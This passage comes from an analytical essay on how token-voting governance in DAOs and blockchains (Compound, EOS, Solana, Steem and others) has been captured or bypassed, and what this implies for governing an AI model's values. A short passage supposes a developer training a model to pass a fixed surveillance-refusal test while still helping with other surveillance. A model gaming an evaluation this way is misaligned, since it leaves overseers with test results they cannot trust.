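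A timelock would have given BonkDAO's team time to react, but only if somebody was watching and could cancel the payment. In 2023, an attacker tested whether anyone was watching Synthetify, another Solana project, by submitting more than 20 pointless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them, so the attacker hid a theft in a later proposal, which passed without opposition in a seven-day vote.

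Attackers targeted other projects besides BonkDAO in 2026. In June an attacker bought more than half the supply of a token called Token of Power, passed a proposal that created 10 billion more tokens, and used them to take about $1.58 million from a trading pool, AMBCrypto reports. BarnBridge, a dormant project, lost a few hundred thousand dollars in a takeover that summer, according to Sandmark's *BarnBridge Becomes Second Dormant-DAO Takeover in a Month, BlockSec Warns*.

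Noticing such an attack can be enough to stop it. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) describes a nearly identical proposal at a project called Reserve, where voters rejected it within 24 hours of its discovery. Hypernative sells monitoring and Reserve's defenders were its customers, so it had a commercial reason to tell the story. Still, as in the other cases, the holders who won were the ones who knew they had to vote.

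### Compound: votes held back until the last half hour

Compound, one of the best-known lending projects on Ethereum, had a token vote captured in July 2024. Its members knew about the threat and had already beaten it twice, so low turnout can't explain the capture.

The campaign began with a request for 92,000 of the DAO's COMP tokens. The proposers had not discussed it on Compound's forum, and the project's security adviser warned against it, according to Digital Money Box's *$25 Million Drained From Compound (COMP) Treasury In Latest Governance Exploit Incident*. That proposal and a second one failed. The third was for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million or 5 percent of the treasury, according to the entry on the vote in Web3 Is Going Great's *RaveDAO accused of pump-and-dump as token crashes 98%*.

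*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced the votes behind it to 29 wallets. Over four months, these wallets had received more than 560,000 tokens from company-run exchanges, mainly KuCoin and Bybit. They borrowed another 118,089 from Compound's own lending service, which brought the total to over 680,000, about twice the 325,000 that people on the forum suspected.

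Fewer members voted against each successive proposal, probably because they expected the third to fail like the others. With 34 minutes left, the third proposal had fewer than 120,000 votes in favour. The group then cast 563,591 more, the last of them eight minutes before the close. The proposal passed with 682,191 votes in favour, a margin of less than 50,000. The group dropped the grant a few days later, before anyone had carried it out, in exchange for work on a scheme to share Compound's income with token holders.

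Holding votes back like this is called vote sniping, and a few DAOs have rules against it. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the final day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound proposal. Both rules leave the decision with token holders, but they help only if enough opponents hold tokens and can return to vote in time.

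Compound chose a stronger remedy and appointed a vetoer, who can cancel a proposal even after it has passed. The researchers believe a vetoer would have been justified in stopping the grant because of the late votes and the hostility on the forum. But by their account, the group had exploited the voting rules without breaking any. A veto would have rested on one party's judgement that the forum represented the community better than the vote did.

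### How many DAOs remain exposed

Pahari and colleagues then checked whether other DAOs had the same weaknesses. They selected 48 of those with the largest treasuries on Ethereum as of May 2024, leaving out DAOs that were closed to the public or had not voted for six months. For each, they read the governance code and official documentation and recorded who may propose a change, how voting works, who carries out the result and who can cancel it.

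Half of the 48 DAOs voted on the blockchain. In nine of those 24, a successful proposal could take effect immediately, and the other 15 had a wait of one to three days. The remaining DAOs voted on a separate website, which is free to use and attracts more voters. In most of these, a few trusted people then had to carry out the decision through a multisig. They could block any proposal by doing nothing, even if the rules didn't mention a veto.

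In the whole sample, 44 DAOs had no protection against vote sniping, and 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven DAOs (Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex) had all the weaknesses that the Compound group had used. Some may have changed their rules since the researchers examined them. The weaknesses alone also don't make an attack profitable, especially where voters have as little power as Uniswap's.

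The study also offers some evidence that vetoes work. It classes ten of the 28 incidents in the earlier review as attacks by people who acquired tokens. Five of these attacks failed, and Pahari and colleagues say that in each of the five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Indexed Finance does not fit this account well, because Feichtinger and colleagues attribute its escape to luck and the threat of locking the assets away. The sample is also far too small to show how much a veto improves a DAO's chances.

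A veto fails if its holder isn't watching. In September 2021 an attacker bought 4 percent of Yuan Finance's tokens and passed a proposal that gave them the power to create new tokens. The project's developers could have cancelled the proposal but did not. The attacker took roughly $280,000 from exchange pools before the developers blocked later attempts on the treasury.

A veto can also overrule a real majority. That same month, somebody proposed transferring control of Venus, a lending project, to a new team, and promised $29 million worth of tokens to holders who supported the plan. The proposal won the vote, but the developers cancelled it. This saved the treasury, but also showed that token holders governed Venus only as long as the developers agreed. Pahari and colleagues conclude that vetoes make DAOs safer and less decentralized.

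People who can cancel or veto proposals may have interests of their own. In July 2022 the team behind Yam Finance cancelled a disguised proposal that would have given an attacker the project's $3.1 million treasury. Days earlier, Yam's token holders had voted to let themselves exchange each token, then trading at 11 cents, for a 25-cent share of that treasury, and the team had called for a new vote. Token holders got the exchange they had voted for a few months later. An AI developer with a veto could likewise protect a model's values from a hostile buyer, but could also block a change that most users wanted.

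### Renting votes, and hiding the purchase

Feichtinger and colleagues examined Paladin Lending, a real service similar to the vote-renting contract that Buterin had imagined. Customers pay a fee to use the votes of pooled tokens for a limited time. Paladin requires no collateral because customers can't withdraw the tokens. By 2024 it had almost no tokens left to rent, too few for anyone to capture a DAO through it alone.

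A later service, LobbyFi, attracted more. Token owners delegate their votes to it, and it sells the whole block for one decision at a time, at a fixed price or by auction. In April 2025 a customer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for the votes of 19.3 million tokens in the Arbitrum DAO. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* values those tokens at over $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15 percent as much as the tokens would have. The buyer used them to back a candidate for a committee that oversees some of Arbitrum's work. The candidate finished in the top five of 12 candidates, but only three won seats, as a delegate noted in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum.

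LobbyFi's block was large for one delegate but well short of control. *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* estimates that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be confident of forcing through a harmful proposal. LobbyFi is also a private company whose staff choose which decisions to sell. By default they vote against proposals they consider harmful or designed to extract money. When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, they generally charge 1 percent of the expected gain. A proposal to change a model's values might pass this screening more easily than a theft, because no money would leave the treasury.

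Purchases on Paladin and LobbyFi are public, which gives opponents a chance to respond. A Dark DAO, a hidden pool of bought votes that pays its members only if they vote as directed, would remove that chance. Hacking Distributed introduced the idea in 2018, along with a simple working attack on CarbonVote, a popular system for polling token holders. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built two working prototypes for *DAO Decentralization* (2023). The main one runs on a blockchain whose computers use special hardware to keep a program's data secret, even from the computers' owners. The "Lite" version is easier to use but hides less.

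Nobody has publicly identified a Dark DAO in use. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in 2024, and *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* found no sign of one in Arbitrum. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a well-made Dark DAO would be very hard to detect. Austgen and colleagues argue that votes in most DAOs are still too concentrated for mass bribery to be much use, which is a better reason to think the danger lies in the future.

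### When attackers go after the guardians

Arbitrum gives its emergency powers to a 12-member Security Council, which can make urgent repairs or veto a DAO decision if nine members sign. Miller (2026) reports in *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million After Hack by Lazarus Group* that the council used its powers in April 2026 to freeze $70 million linked to a North Korean theft. But token holders elect the council, so someone who buys enough votes may be able to choose its members too.

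In late 2025, a security firm called blockful openly tested this by spending 1.4 ether on LobbyFi votes for its own candidacy, and announced that it would resign if it won. Delegates who had held back some of their votes then pushed it out of the six winning places. *Governance Security*, blockful's forum post about the test, estimates that guaranteeing a seat would take about 30 million tokens, or $8.5 million. Four members could block an emergency repair, and at that price four seats would cost about $34 million. The firm also points out that the exchange Binance held over 800 million of the tokens, enough to vote council members out by itself.

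Other delegates disagreed about what the test had proved. Some welcomed it and noted that the DAO had lowered its quorum twice that year. Entropy, a company that works for the DAO, replied that everyone already knew about the risk, and that blockful had endangered Arbitrum's reputation to create demand for its own research. Both sides have a point. The defence worked, but the attacker had warned the defenders, which a hostile buyer would not have done.

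An attacker can also take over a council without an election. In April 2026 somebody gained control of the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a finance project on Solana, and stole about $280 million, 14 times what BonkDAO lost with no council. Observers suspected that the attacker had deceived people who held those powers, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). A council protects against bought votes, but it concentrates power in a few people whom an attacker can trick, bribe or threaten.

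Many projects seem willing to accept more centralization. Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, reports that several large DAOs have moved in that direction. An AI network that did the same would be harder to capture through its token, but it would also look more like the companies it was meant to replace.

### From treasuries to values

These cases show that people can capture token votes by borrowing, buying or deceiving, sometimes very cheaply. They don't show how often this happens. Feichtinger and colleagues found their incidents by searching the web and asking experts, so the list favours attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about. It also can't include votes that an attacker could have won but never tried to. A change to a model's values would be less likely to make such a list because it is harder to notice than a theft.

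Nearly all the attackers wanted money, and the few exceptions mostly wanted a business decision. In October 2020 the project B.Protocol used a flash loan to speed up approval of its own proposal at MakerDAO. The buyer at Arbitrum wanted a committee seat for a candidate, and Justin Sun wanted control of Steem. None of them set out to change what a project stood for. Nobody knows how many people would pay to change an AI's values. Such attempts have been rare so far, but perhaps only because few AI networks have been worth the effort.

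The closest case to a fight over a commitment happened at Tribe DAO in 2022. After thieves took $80 million from lending pools the DAO was responsible for, its members voted to compensate every victim. The core team then called another vote, citing legal risks, and members narrowly voted to cancel the promise. Two of the victims, the projects Olympus and Frax, had lost about $21 million between them. They publicly offered token holders roughly 10 cents per token, over $9 million in total, to support repayment. In September the DAO voted to repay everyone.

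In that case, bribery restored a promise that an ordinary vote had broken. But it worked because two organised victims could spend $9 million to recover $21 million. People who would be harmed by a surveillance model are unlikely to have that much money or to hear about the vote in time.

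## Documentary history: what became of written constitutions under token voting

Several networks run by token holders have adopted written constitutions. These are the closest precedents for a document that sets an AI's values, because each describes how a shared system should behave and who may change the rules.

Software enforces some clauses in these constitutions, and the network's computers reject any transaction that breaks them. A cap on treasury payments can work this way. Other clauses, such as a ban on helping with surveillance, need interpretation, so a person has to decide whether somebody broke the rule, and other people have to act on that decision.

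### EOS: an amendment rule that nobody could satisfy

The EOS blockchain launched in mid-2018 with an interim constitution. EOS token holders elect 21 block producers, who run the computers that add transactions to the blockchain. The constitution forbade members to give or accept anything of value for a vote, barred anyone from holding more than 10 percent of the tokens, and sent disputes to a panel called the EOS Core Arbitration Forum.

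Only a vote of token holders could amend the text. At least 15 percent of all tokens had to take part, with at least 10 percent more yes votes than no votes, and the result had to hold for 30 days in a row within a 120-day period.

Block.one, the company that designed the EOS software, almost immediately wanted to scrap this constitution. *Block.one Wants to Rewrite the Entire EOS Constitution* (2018) reports that the company proposed a second version on 28 June 2018, during a dispute over how to deal with hacks and scams. Block.one argued that block producers and network-wide arbitrators should not enforce terms that code cannot evaluate. It said people who wanted such terms enforced could write a separate program to collect complaints, appoint judges and carry out their rulings. Block.one's draft dropped the ban on vote buying but kept the 15 percent amendment rule.

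The ban on vote buying was such a term, because the software records who voted for whom but not why. In September 2018 somebody leaked a spreadsheet from the exchange Huobi, which was also a block producer. It appeared to show Huobi voting for 20 of the 21 producers and 16 of them voting for Huobi in return, according to The Block's *Leak reveals collusion on EOS blockchain* (2018). Techzine reported that Huobi denied the accusations. In *Oct 1, 2018 Statement*, Block.one's chief executive, Blumer (2018), called them unverified and said the company might vote alongside other holders to protect the election.

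Even if the spreadsheet was genuine, somebody had to decide whether a vote given in return was "of value", and the voting records alone weren't enough to decide that. *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS* (2022) found four accounts that had voted for one another, several of them through proxies. The pattern is suspicious, but two producers might also vote for each other because each thinks the other is competent. CoinDesk's *On EOS Blockchain, Vote Buying Is Business as Usual* (2020) reported that vote buying was accepted practice on EOS by February 2020.

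By then the constitution that banned it was gone, and the arbitrators had already lost their authority. In December 2018 they ordered a change to the private key that controlled an account, and the active block producers refused to make it. The arbitrators could interpret the constitution but could not enforce their rulings.

The block producers then replaced the whole text with a user agreement. Coinspeaker's *EOS User Agreement Update Finalized Backing Voting Gridlock* (15 April 2019) reports that 21 of 30 producers signed it, a count that presumably includes reserve producers. According to Stokes's *The EOS User Agreement is Live!* (2019), the referendum on the agreement had drawn only 1.7 percent of the tokens, or about 17 million, when the amendment rule required roughly 155 million.

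Stokes defended the change on several grounds. He said the 15 percent figure had been a guess and turnout was never going to reach it. He also pointed out that the constitution was labelled interim, to last until a referendum ratified a permanent one, and that it didn't define ratification. Finally, he cited its severability clause, a common contract term that keeps the rest of a document in force if one part is invalid. "We essentially declared Article XI invalid today," he wrote, referring to the amendment rule.

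That last defence could justify removing any clause. A severability clause keeps the rest of a text in force after someone with authority strikes out part of it, but it doesn't give that authority to the people the text is supposed to bind. Stokes's better argument is that token holders had approved the change indirectly by electing the producers. But that depends on honest elections, which the vote-trading allegations had put in doubt.

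The drafters presumably set the turnout threshold to make the constitution hard to change. Since token holders couldn't reach it, the power to amend passed to the people who ran the computers. The same could happen in an AI network that required 60 percent turnout for any change to its model's values. Eventually the values would need correcting, no vote would reach the threshold, and whoever publishes the official weights would make the change without a valid vote.

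### Cardano: a term limit that the ledger counts

The blockchain Cardano has built more of its rules into software. Holders of its token, ada, delegate their votes to representatives. Two-thirds of a constitutional committee must agree that a proposal complies with the constitution. The software that keeps the network's ledger rejects any decision that breaks certain numerical limits.

The renewal of four committee seats in 2026 shows how strictly the ledger enforces term limits. Cardano measures time in epochs of five days, and the seats were due to expire at the end of epoch 653, in early September. After a public election and an independent audit, *Update Constitutional Committee 2026* proposed to give the winners terms ending at epoch 799. The ledger rejects any term longer than 146 epochs, about two years, so the new terms could not begin before epoch 653, the last epoch of the old ones,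 even if a unanimous vote had approved them earlier.

The 15 percent turnout rule on EOS was just as exact as this one, but it was not binding because no program checked the turnout before the new text took effect.

The ledger can also enforce only what it can count. Two of the four winners, Cardano Curia and Philip DiSarro, were already on the committee. The limit applies to each term separately, so both could serve another full two years. Re-election defeats the limit's purpose if it was meant to bring in new people, but not if it was meant to make members face the voters regularly.

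The ledger also cannot check whether committee members interpret the constitution honestly. Seats go to the candidates with the most voting power behind them, so the committee is open to the same kind of capture as Arbitrum's Security Council. The roles of committee member and representative also overlap. DiSarro appears to be the representative listed as Phil UPLC, who was the fifth-largest representative by mid-November, after the votes delegated to him rose from 80.9 million to 230.6 million ada in about four weeks.

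The body of representatives is shrinking too. DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*, a review of Cardano votes up to mid-November 2026, reports that 196 representatives had voted in the previous 12 epochs, the fewest since January 2025. EMURGO and Yoroi together held 601 million ada of delegated votes, about 11 percent of the total. Treasury payments need support from 67 percent of the representatives' voting power, which is a strong defence against the kind of theft BonkDAO suffered. One request for 22 million ada, most of it to buy copper, ended with 0.5 percent support.

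### Sky: influence outside the rulebook

Sky, the lending project formerly named MakerDAO, has a rulebook called the Atlas, and some sections are meant to be especially hard to change. In February 2025, an emergency vote presented as a defence against a "governance attack" set off an open quarrel among Sky's members. A more serious crisis over loans followed in late 2026.

*Wallet tied to Sky founder borrowed $1M days before his company collapsed* (Wise, 2026) reports that in October a wallet tied to Sky's founder, Rune Christensen, borrowed $1 million less than a week before his game studio went bankrupt. The wallet already owed far more, and by mid-November its debt to one of Sky's savings pools exceeded $76 million, about half of everything the pool had lent. Ordinary depositors could not withdraw their money. Wise could not confirm whether any of the borrowed money had gone to the studio.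 The rating agency S&P had noted a month earlier that Christensen's role was "highly centralized" and that he effectively influenced key decisions.

Jones (2026) reports in *Rune Christensen Leaves Sky Board Amid Insider Loan Crisis* that Christensen has since left the board of the Sky Frontier Foundation but remains an adviser. On 30 November, Calteram, a company linked to him, still owed 75 million USDS (Sky's dollar-linked currency). Sky approved 25 million USDS for debt repayment.

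The pool lends to people who put up Sky's governance token as collateral, so the borrower apparently had no need to amend the Atlas. Making a rule hard to change does little to limit a founder whose influence comes from tokens, reputation and habit. An AI network could likewise keep its charter unchanged while one person decided which data to train on and which version to release.

### Solana: a vote under the rules on the ballot

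Solana, another large blockchain, adopted a constitution in August 2026 after three years of preparation. Its validators, who run the network's computers, first debated who should have a vote. In 2023 they voted to keep that right to themselves, partly because they would have to enforce the result, according to cfl0ws in *Before the Constitution*. A bitter vote on inflation in 2025 made the process look inadequate. Under the new system, a validator still votes by default with all its stake, the tokens that holders have locked up to support it, but those holders can override its vote for their own share.

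*Solana Constitution and Declaration Consultation Event*, an invitation to validators, describes an "aspirational" Declaration of the network's values and objectives and a separate, "operational" Constitution of processes, thresholds and discussion periods.

According to Solana's *Governance FAQ*, a proposal must first attract support from 15 percent of the stake. It passes if at least a third of all stake takes part, counting abstentions, and two-thirds of the participating stake votes in favour. The constitution itself set these rules, so the network voted on it under its own terms. This circularity did no harm, because the constitution would have passed under almost any majority rule. It received 85.97 percent in favour and 2.06 percent against, with the rest abstaining, according to The Defiant's *Solana Validators Approve Doubling Disinflation in First Governance Vote*.

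Two days before voting was due to open, a contributor pointed out that the official voting website showed a quorum of 60 percent instead of the one-third set by Article IV.3 of the constitution (Solana Compass, 2026). The mistake affected only the display. If the quorum had really been 60 percent, the constitution would have failed, because only 51.96 percent of the stake took part. Two other proposals on the same ballot, both about money, had turnout of just over 60 percent.

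The outcome of one of those two proposals, to change transaction fees, depended on whether abstentions counted. It received 53.90 percent in favour and 18.92 percent against, with 27.18 percent abstaining, and failed under the rule in the FAQ. An earlier description of the rules by Solana Compass had no quorum and left abstentions out of the count. Without abstentions, the proposal would have had 74 percent in favour and passed.

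The other proposal, to cut the creation of new tokens faster, passed with 67.00 percent under the FAQ's rule. It passed only because the exchange Kraken switched about 8.1 million tokens from against to in favour on the last day. Without the switch, support would have been about 64 percent with abstentions counted, too low to pass. The Defiant calculated that the proposal would have passed anyway, but its calculation left out abstentions.

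The vote-counting program also had a fault. If a holder voted before their validator did, and the validator then never voted, the program could drop the holder's ballot. A security firm reported this in July, and a fix went live three weeks before the vote. In the vote, 212 ballots met these conditions. Without the fix, the token proposal would have received 66.65 percent and narrowly failed, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix* (2026). When software enforces a rule, the rule in force is whatever the program does, including its bugs. People noticed these faults partly because they could compare the software with a written rule.

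It is too early to know whether the constitution will restrain anyone. Solana Compass explains that a successful vote is only a mandate. Changing the network requires a separate technical proposal, which goes through the normal upgrade process.

### Whether AI developers are repeating the DAOs' mistake

The former head of growth at the Arbitrum Foundation, whose essay compared Claude's constitution with Arbitrum's, thinks AI developers are repeating an error DAO builders made. The developers write down values and work on training models to follow them without settling who decides on the values, by what process, and who answers for the result. On this view, a specification written by whoever happened to be involved is "a policy memo" and not governance, however carefully it was written. The essay's model of a legitimate process is the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, in which ninety-nine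 people chosen at random heard evidence and debated it. Two-thirds of voters then backed their recommendation in a referendum.

EOS is a problem for the simplest version of this argument. Its constitution specified who could amend it, including the percentage and number of days required, but still lasted less than a year. An amendment procedure protects a text only if the people with the practical power to change the text follow the procedure. For an AI, those are the people who train the model, pay for the computers and control the official download page. Some constitutions make explicit where such power lies. *NEAR House of Stake Constitution* (2026), a proposal for the NEAR blockchain, places the constitution below a foundation's legal documents.

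A defender of the essay's proposal could answer that the EOS vote lacked legitimacy for other reasons. Hardly anyone took part, and there was no deliberation beforehand like the Irish assembly's, which lasted months. That is fair, but it makes the proposal much more demanding, because a network would need a respected process as well as a written one, and token holders have no obligation to spend months listening to evidence.

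A more modest case for written rules is that they help people object together even when nobody enforces them. Buterin compares governance to go and stop flags, and a clear breach of a published rule can serve as such a flag because everyone sees it at once. Anyone could work out that the EOS referendum had fallen short by a factor of nine, and Stokes evidently felt he had to explain the shortfall away. The contributor who corrected Solana's website could cite an article number.

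But the two objections had very different results. Nobody stood to lose from correcting the Solana website. On EOS the objection was just as clear, but the people in breach wanted the new agreement, and Stokes was pleased to note that nobody had split the network over it. A text can help people catch honest mistakes, but it works against a deliberate breach only if enough people care to act.

### Which kind of clause an AI's values would be

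Software can enforce much of the procedure around a model, such as counting votes, imposing a delay and requiring particular people to sign. It can also confirm that a published file is exactly the one voters approved, because changing any of the weights changes the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. These checks don't test how the model behaves.

Nearly all the values need interpretation, and the two departing Cardano representatives showed how flexible interpretation can be. Yoroi had said it would abstain on treasury requests unless one showed "an extraordinary, immediate strategic necessity", and EMURGO had adopted the same test. Both then voted for a 9.6-million-ada request to build an evidence management system for police forces, which EMURGO called "a high-impact strategic imperative". It may have been one, but under this test the representatives decided that for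 themselves.

Suppose the same request came to an AI network whose charter bans help with surveillance. Sorting recordings that the police already hold seems different from following people through the streets, but a model that can match faces across recordings could be useful for both. The word "surveillance" doesn't settle whether the ban covers the request. Under Block.one's principle, the network would leave such a clause alone, along with nearly everything else in a document like Claude's constitution.

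A network could replace the value with a test, such as accepting new weights only if the model refuses at least 95 percent of a fixed list of surveillance requests. Software can enforce the percentage, but somebody still has to write the list and judge what counts as a refusal. A developer who knows the list can also train a model to refuse those requests and help with other surveillance requests.

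Another way is to let people interpret the clause and have software carry out their decision, as Block.one suggested for disputes and as Cardano does with its committee. This would fix the weakness of the EOS arbitrators, whose rulings the producers could ignore, but it would also give people more reason to try to control the interpreters.

An AI also differs from a blockchain in that a trained model interprets its values with every request, including in cases its developers never anticipated, without needing a committee. If training has worked, a surveillance ban can therefore have some force even though no smart contract could check it. But this enforcement is stored in the weights, so anyone who retrains the model can change how it interprets the charter without changing the text.

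## Natural experiments: what happened when blockchains split over their rules

Stokes was pleased that nobody had split EOS over its new user agreement. The losing side did start its own version of the network in four other disputes, on Ethereum in 2016, Bitcoin in 2017, Steem in 2020 and Bitcoin again in 2026. Each time, the old and new rules coexisted, at least briefly, and people could choose between them.

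Both versions of a split blockchain begin with the same history. Unless one side decides otherwise, someone who owned ten coins before the split owns ten on each version afterwards and can sell either set. The two prices therefore roughly measure how much people value each version, although traders care about many things besides the disputed rule. The comparison also leaves out disputes in which the losers stayed, as they did on EOS.

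### Ethereum, 2016: reversing a theft

Ethereum was founded on the promise that nobody could interfere with a running program or reverse a completed payment. In June 2016, somebody exploited the smart contract that held investors' money in The DAO, the first attempt at a decentralized autonomous organization on Ethereum. The thief took ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $50 million, as Feichtinger and colleagues recount. Under Ethereum's founding promise, nobody could reverse the theft.

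No authority could return the money. According to Fortune (2016), friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried to steal it back and partly succeeded. Returning all of it required rewriting the record through a hard fork, a rule change that the old software rejects. Anyone who doesn't install the new software ends up on a separate chain.

The Ethereum Foundation, which paid for much of the network's development, did not want to be seen making the decision. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make it. The foundation let a CarbonVote poll, with one vote per ether, set its software's default, which users could override. About 87 percent of the coins voted favoured the fork, but turnout was only 4.5 percent by Buterin's figure.

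An opinion article in Bitcoin Magazine objected that voting closed in less than 24 hours and was publicized only in a blog post and on Twitter and Reddit. It also pointed to conflicts of interest, since former Ethereum developers had founded The DAO and several people at the foundation owned DAO tokens.

Miners, who ran the computers that added blocks to the chain, also had to choose a side. Most worked in pools that shared their income, and some pools polled their members. In ethermine's poll, 75 percent of the vote, weighted by computing power, supported the fork. In ethpool's, 65 percent opposed it, but the pool joined the fork anyway because the other large pools were joining and it would not risk its income on a chain that everyone else would probably abandon.

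On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether, including what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract that repaid The DAO's investors. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85 percent of miners were on the new chain. Six days later, in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, he announced that the foundation would put its resources into that chain, now called ETH. He cited the coin vote and the choices applications and infrastructure providers had already made.

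A minority kept the original chain running. They called it Ethereum Classic and issued a declaration of independence that described the blockchain as "absolute truth" and defended its unaltered record. The exchange Poloniex began trading the minority's coins within days, which gave miners a reason to keep producing them. At the end of 2024, each coin sold for less than 1 percent of the price of an ether.

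The promise never to rewrite the record has therefore survived on the minority's chain, but few people use it. The thief's coins survived there too, because the majority's correction did not affect that chain.

### Bitcoin, 2017: the size of a block

Bitcoin's users disagreed about whether to raise the limit of one megabyte on each block of transactions. A new block appears about every ten minutes, so the limit held the network to roughly seven transactions a second. Supporters of larger blocks hoped to keep Bitcoin cheap enough for everyday payments. Opponents replied that larger blocks need more storage and bandwidth, so fewer people could afford to check the whole record themselves. Each side could cite a goal from Bitcoin's original paper: electronic cash for the supporters, and freedom from trusted middlemen for the opponents.

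The argument over Bitcoin's block size limit had lasted well over a year by July 2016. That month *Hard Forks*, a post on AVC, a venture capitalist's blog, reported that most of Bitcoin's core developers seemed to oppose a hard fork because they considered it risky. Nobody held a binding vote. In May 2017, companies with more than 80 percent of Bitcoin's mining power signed an agreement to double the limit, but its organisers cancelled the plan in November because it lacked wider support.

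Supporters of much larger blocks had already left on 1 August 2017, when they started Bitcoin Cash with a block size limit of eight megabytes. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) lists this split and those of Ethereum and Steem as known uses of forking when a community cannot agree. The main exchanges kept the name Bitcoin for the original chain, and at the end of 2024 one Bitcoin Cash coin sold for about half a percent of the price of a bitcoin.

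The failed agreement is good evidence about who decides a blockchain's rules. Its signatories ran most of the mining computers, which add blocks to the chain, so they could have produced larger blocks at any time. But the software that most users ran would have rejected those blocks, and miners earn an income only if somebody will buy their coins.

### Steem, 2020: a purchase, a freeze and a takeover

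The dispute on Steem was over a promise that nobody had written into code. The blockchain went live in March 2016, about a week earlier than most of its developers expected, and its two co-founders used the head start to mine some 80 percent of the first tokens. Their company, Steemit Inc., ran the main website, where authors earned tokens for popular posts. The company said it would use the founders' stake to develop the network and would not vote with it. By early 2020 the stake had shrunk to an estimated 20 to 30 percent of all tokens.

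Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought the company and the stake for just under $8 million and announced the deal on 14 February 2020. He planned to move Steem's token to Tron. His representative later told users that nothing in the contract limited what he could do with the stake.

Steem's rules make a large stake unusually powerful. Holders elect 20 block producers, and 17 producers can change any rule. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues explain in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* that each holder may support up to 30 candidates, with the holder's whole stake counting toward each one. A group with 40 percent of the stake can therefore fill all 20 seats if the other 60 percent is spread so widely that no other candidate gets 40 percent.

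The producers acted first, installing an upgrade in late February that stopped five accounts holding the founders' stake from voting or moving tokens. They had planned it in a private chat group and saw it as putting the company's old promise into code. Sun called it a crime by "malicious hackers" who had frozen 65 million tokens that Steemit legally owned. He had reason to be alarmed, because a small committee had shown it could freeze anybody's property without asking the token holders.

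Li and his co-authors used the blockchain's data to reconstruct how Sun's side took over the network in 44 minutes on 2 March. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts converted tokens worth $7,469,573 into voting power, and they and six other accounts assigned their votes to a single proxy. Over the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates whom almost nobody had supported, and they took all 20 elected seats. In the last nine minutes, the new producers lifted the freeze, and the founders' stake was immediately used to keep them in office.

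Most of the borrowed votes belonged to other people. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* that eight of the accounts had behaved identically that day. They included three of the frozen accounts and the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, which Sun owned. The exchanges had never voted on Steem before, and they were voting with their customers' tokens. Staking the tokens to vote also locked up the customers' money, because staked tokens take 13 weeks to withdraw. Dan Hensley, an influential user, had almost a million tokens at Binance and learned that they had helped to defeat his side.

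Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved what he thought was a routine upgrade and that Binance "didn't take a penny", according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Huobi said it had understood from Tron that the network was under attack. The Block's *Tron takeover?* quotes Buterin, who said the episode was apparently the first big "de facto bribe attack" on coin voting, because exchanges give depositors convenience and take their votes.

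If the exchanges were telling the truth, Sun needed only to describe the change as a security fix, without bribing anyone, to a few people who controlled other people's votes and had no interest in Steem's politics. Steem's users had known how many tokens the exchanges held but had thought of exchanges as neutral.

### Steem's resistance and the departure to Hive

Steem's users fought back before they left. Within a day they sent nearly 40,000 transactions to vote or delegate votes, a hundred times the daily average. A respected member published a list of candidates to support. By 8 March the two sides held ten seats each, and neither could alter the rules because a change needed 17 approvals. Both sides then bought tokens, and each purchase pushed up the price of the next. On 16 March Sun received another 2.6 million tokens from Binance and regained the advantage.

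A different voting rule would have made the organised defence much stronger. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* models such contests as a game. In it, an attacker who needs 17 of 20 seats should spread votes evenly over exactly 17 candidates, and the defenders should concentrate theirs on the four seats they need for a veto. On Steem, both sides could put their full stake behind every candidate, so the attacker needed only slightly more tokens than the defenders. If each token could support just one candidate, defenders with 100 tokens would put 25 behind each of their four, and the attacker would need more than 25 for each of 17 candidates, or over 425. This defence works only if the defenders coordinate, and before 2 March Steem's users had scattered much of their voting power among low-ranking candidates.

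EOS, which has a similar system, withstood a comparable challenge. In December 2021 Block.one planned to transfer founders' tokens, about 6 percent of the supply, to another company. The block producers stopped Block.one from controlling those tokens, and nobody unseated them. Li and his co-authors attribute this to EOS's greater resistance to takeovers, though the stake was also much smaller than Sun's.

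On 20 March the original producers and their supporters launched Hive. It copied Steem's posts, accounts and balances but left out the founders' stake, so Sun's purchase gave him no votes there. Hive also withheld tokens from people who had voted for his producers, many of them Korean. They kept their tokens on Steem, but the new community had begun by punishing its opponents. ForkLog reports that Hive made holders wait 30 days before voting with newly staked tokens, to prevent another sudden takeover.

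Binance and Huobi, which had voted with Sun less than three weeks earlier, now supported Hive. CoinDesk (2020) reported that the exchanges promised customers one new token for each Steem token held.

Leaving was expensive for people who still had tokens staked on Steem. In April Steem's producers froze eight accounts that held $3.2 million. In May they took 23 million tokens, worth about $5 million, from 65 accounts. An anonymous sympathiser diverted the tokens to the exchange Bittrex and asked it to return them to their owners. Bittrex put them under review instead, and the owners sued. Steemit's website also hid posts that mentioned Hive. Sun said in April that he had withdrawn his producers and in May that he had no part in the seizure. His opponents replied that his stake still kept the new producers in office.

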